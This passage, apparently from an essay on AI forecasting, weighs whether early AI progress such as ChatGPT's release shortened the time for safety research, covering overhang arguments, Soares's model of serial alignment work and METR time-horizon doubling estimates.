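Christiano also thinks that a year close to dangerous AI is worth more than a year now, because most safety research becomes far more useful once researchers can study such systems. If persistence is p, speeding up today's AI by a year removes one year from the early period and adds 1 − p years to the later one. The gain and loss are equal when a later year is worth 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as much as an early one, which is twice as much at a persistence of 0.5 and about 1.1 times as much at 0.1. This argument for early progress is therefore stronger for someone who expects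 leads to fade. Even so, Christiano judged that faster progress had probably stopped being good for the world around the time of GPT-3.

The size of the rebound depends on what is held back. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for rapid progress after a policy that limits training compute. The limit has to end suddenly, and progress has to be able to catch up with where it would have been. A withheld fine-tuning method fits both conditions fairly well, because one paper can reveal it to everyone and developers can apply it to models they already have. Withheld investment fits the second condition badly, because nobody can build several years' worth of power stations in a few months.

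History offers little support for a general rule that technologies catch up after a period of restraint. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* examined the tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011, looking for catch-up after the restraint between the world wars. The American navy seemed to catch up and the Italian navy perhaps did, but the navies of the other great powers did not. The American case is hard to interpret because a country facing a world war would have built ships quickly even without the earlier restraint.

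A researcher at AI Impacts also described unpublished work on whether unusually large advances in AI and other technologies were followed by slower progress. If each technology progressed on a fixed schedule, a large jump should be followed by a slowdown. The group found no sign of such slowdowns. Its data were limited and probably incomplete, and it had not done rigorous statistics, so this is weak evidence that leads last longer than Christiano expects.

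Critics accept that some rebound is possible but doubt that it cancels the delay. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* calls the rebound a second-order effect and argues that, without detailed evidence, we should expect the direct effect of slowing down to be larger. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects a related argument about hardware. Supporters of that argument hoped that if the smartest AIs always needed most of the world's computers, no single breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of such AIs. The page argues that racing ahead is suicidal because alignment is so far from solved.

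A researcher at OpenAI described a hypothetical case in which using up an overhang early would clearly be good. Pressing a button instantly completes half of the research remaining before human-level AI. Progress then stops until the date when that half would have been finished anyway, and afterwards research continues as it would have without the button. Human-level AI arrives on the same date, but people have had years to study more advanced systems.

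Real techniques differ from the button in two ways, both of which raise persistence. Impressive demonstrations attract money early, and researchers who have better systems for longer use the time to discover more. The first effect is well documented for ChatGPT, but the second is harder to document.

Chain-of-thought prompting is a possible example of the second. Conjecture's researchers argued that progress had been much slower while few people knew about the technique, because laboratories began training models to use it once it was public. Christiano replied that it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay had almost no effect on when advanced AI would arrive. The first reasoning models, which depend on a similar idea, appeared in September 2024, more than two years after the technique became widely known. That gap suggests that developers were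 waiting for better models or training methods, as Christiano's account implies, and that earlier publication would have helped them little.

The overhang argument is therefore fairly convincing for fine-tuning methods on their own. It is weaker for the investment that ChatGPT attracted, because spending on buildings and chips creates capacity that latecomers cannot quickly match.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

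Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that safety researchers should worry about losing even a little time. In his toy model, aligning human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them.

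If human-level AI is 26 years away, the slow pieces, which take 25 years, can be finished with one year to spare. A technique that brings AI forward by two years leaves only 24, which is too few for the slow pieces even if the same work completes all 900 person-years of parallel research. Soares therefore rejects the common defence that a project helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. He thinks such projects usually sacrifice scarce time for research that more people could do later.

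He expects that the work of observing how current models behave can easily be divided among many people. Developing the right concepts is slower, and he compares it to Einstein's work on general relativity. A field may have to learn the subject through a flawed set of ideas before younger researchers can replace those ideas. He doubts that an influx of talented people near the end could fit several rounds of this process into five years.

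The numbers are only an illustration, and the conclusion depends on how much time there is to spare. If human-level AI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm in this model. If it were 20 years away, the slow research would already be too late. When the timing is uncertain, each bit of lost time slightly raises the chance of failure. Suppose the slow research is equally likely to finish at any time from ten years before human-level AI to ten years after it. Losing two and a half weeks then has about a 0.24% chance of turning success into failure. That would be an enormous loss if failure meant human extinction, but a project that took away those weeks would still be worth it if it improved the chance of success by more than 0.24 percentage points.

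Christiano, however, thinks most current safety research is worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe. If slow safety research needs advanced systems to study, starting it early may not help, and having good models sooner could give researchers more time for it. Soares answers that even if many more people start work near a catastrophe, they will still have only a few calendar years.

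Readers raised other objections. One asked how anyone would turn an abstract theory of agents, which Soares considers a good example of slow research, into instructions for a real AI system. Another pointed out that solving alignment would not make every company and country use the solution. A third said that most of the benefits people claim for safety work have not happened yet, so researchers can easily persuade themselves that their own project does more good than harm. This third objection also applies to Soares's preferred research, some of which he accepts might speed up capabilities.

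Whether an early lead persists matters more under his argument, because the important date in his model is the arrival of human-level AI. A chatbot that appears a year early reduces the scarce time only if it also brings that date forward.

### What a few weeks are worth in 2026

A shift of a few weeks covers more progress now than it did in 2022. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate of doubling, a shift of t months multiplies the horizon by 2^(t/3.6).

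Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by 1–4 weeks, and Habryka thought 8–16 weeks. The factors depend on the doubling time, which METR (2026) had earlier estimated at about 196 days since 2019 and about 131 days since 2023.

| Shift | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 4 weeks | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
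| 8 weeks | 1.43 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| 16 weeks | 2.03 | 1.81 | 1.49 |

At the fastest of these rates, Christiano's range corresponds to horizons about 1.05–1.2 times as long, and Habryka's to horizons about 1.4–2 times as long. In November 2026, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. On the same trend, the best public models would have horizons of about 23 hours in a world four weeks behind and about 13 hours in a world sixteen weeks behind.

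The ratios are more reliable than the hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

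However, equal ratios do not always mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so a 20% increase in 2023 represented much less progress than the same increase from half an hour or more.

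Time horizons also cover only part of what AI does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the baseline times are skilled but new to the project, so they take longer than someone who already knows the code. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work.

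Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speedup is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The November update included some tasks that require judgement, such as designing new tests for AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful.

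Horizons may be growing more slowly in companies' everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted, so four extra weeks would have improved its models' performance on everyday work by less than the 19% in the table.
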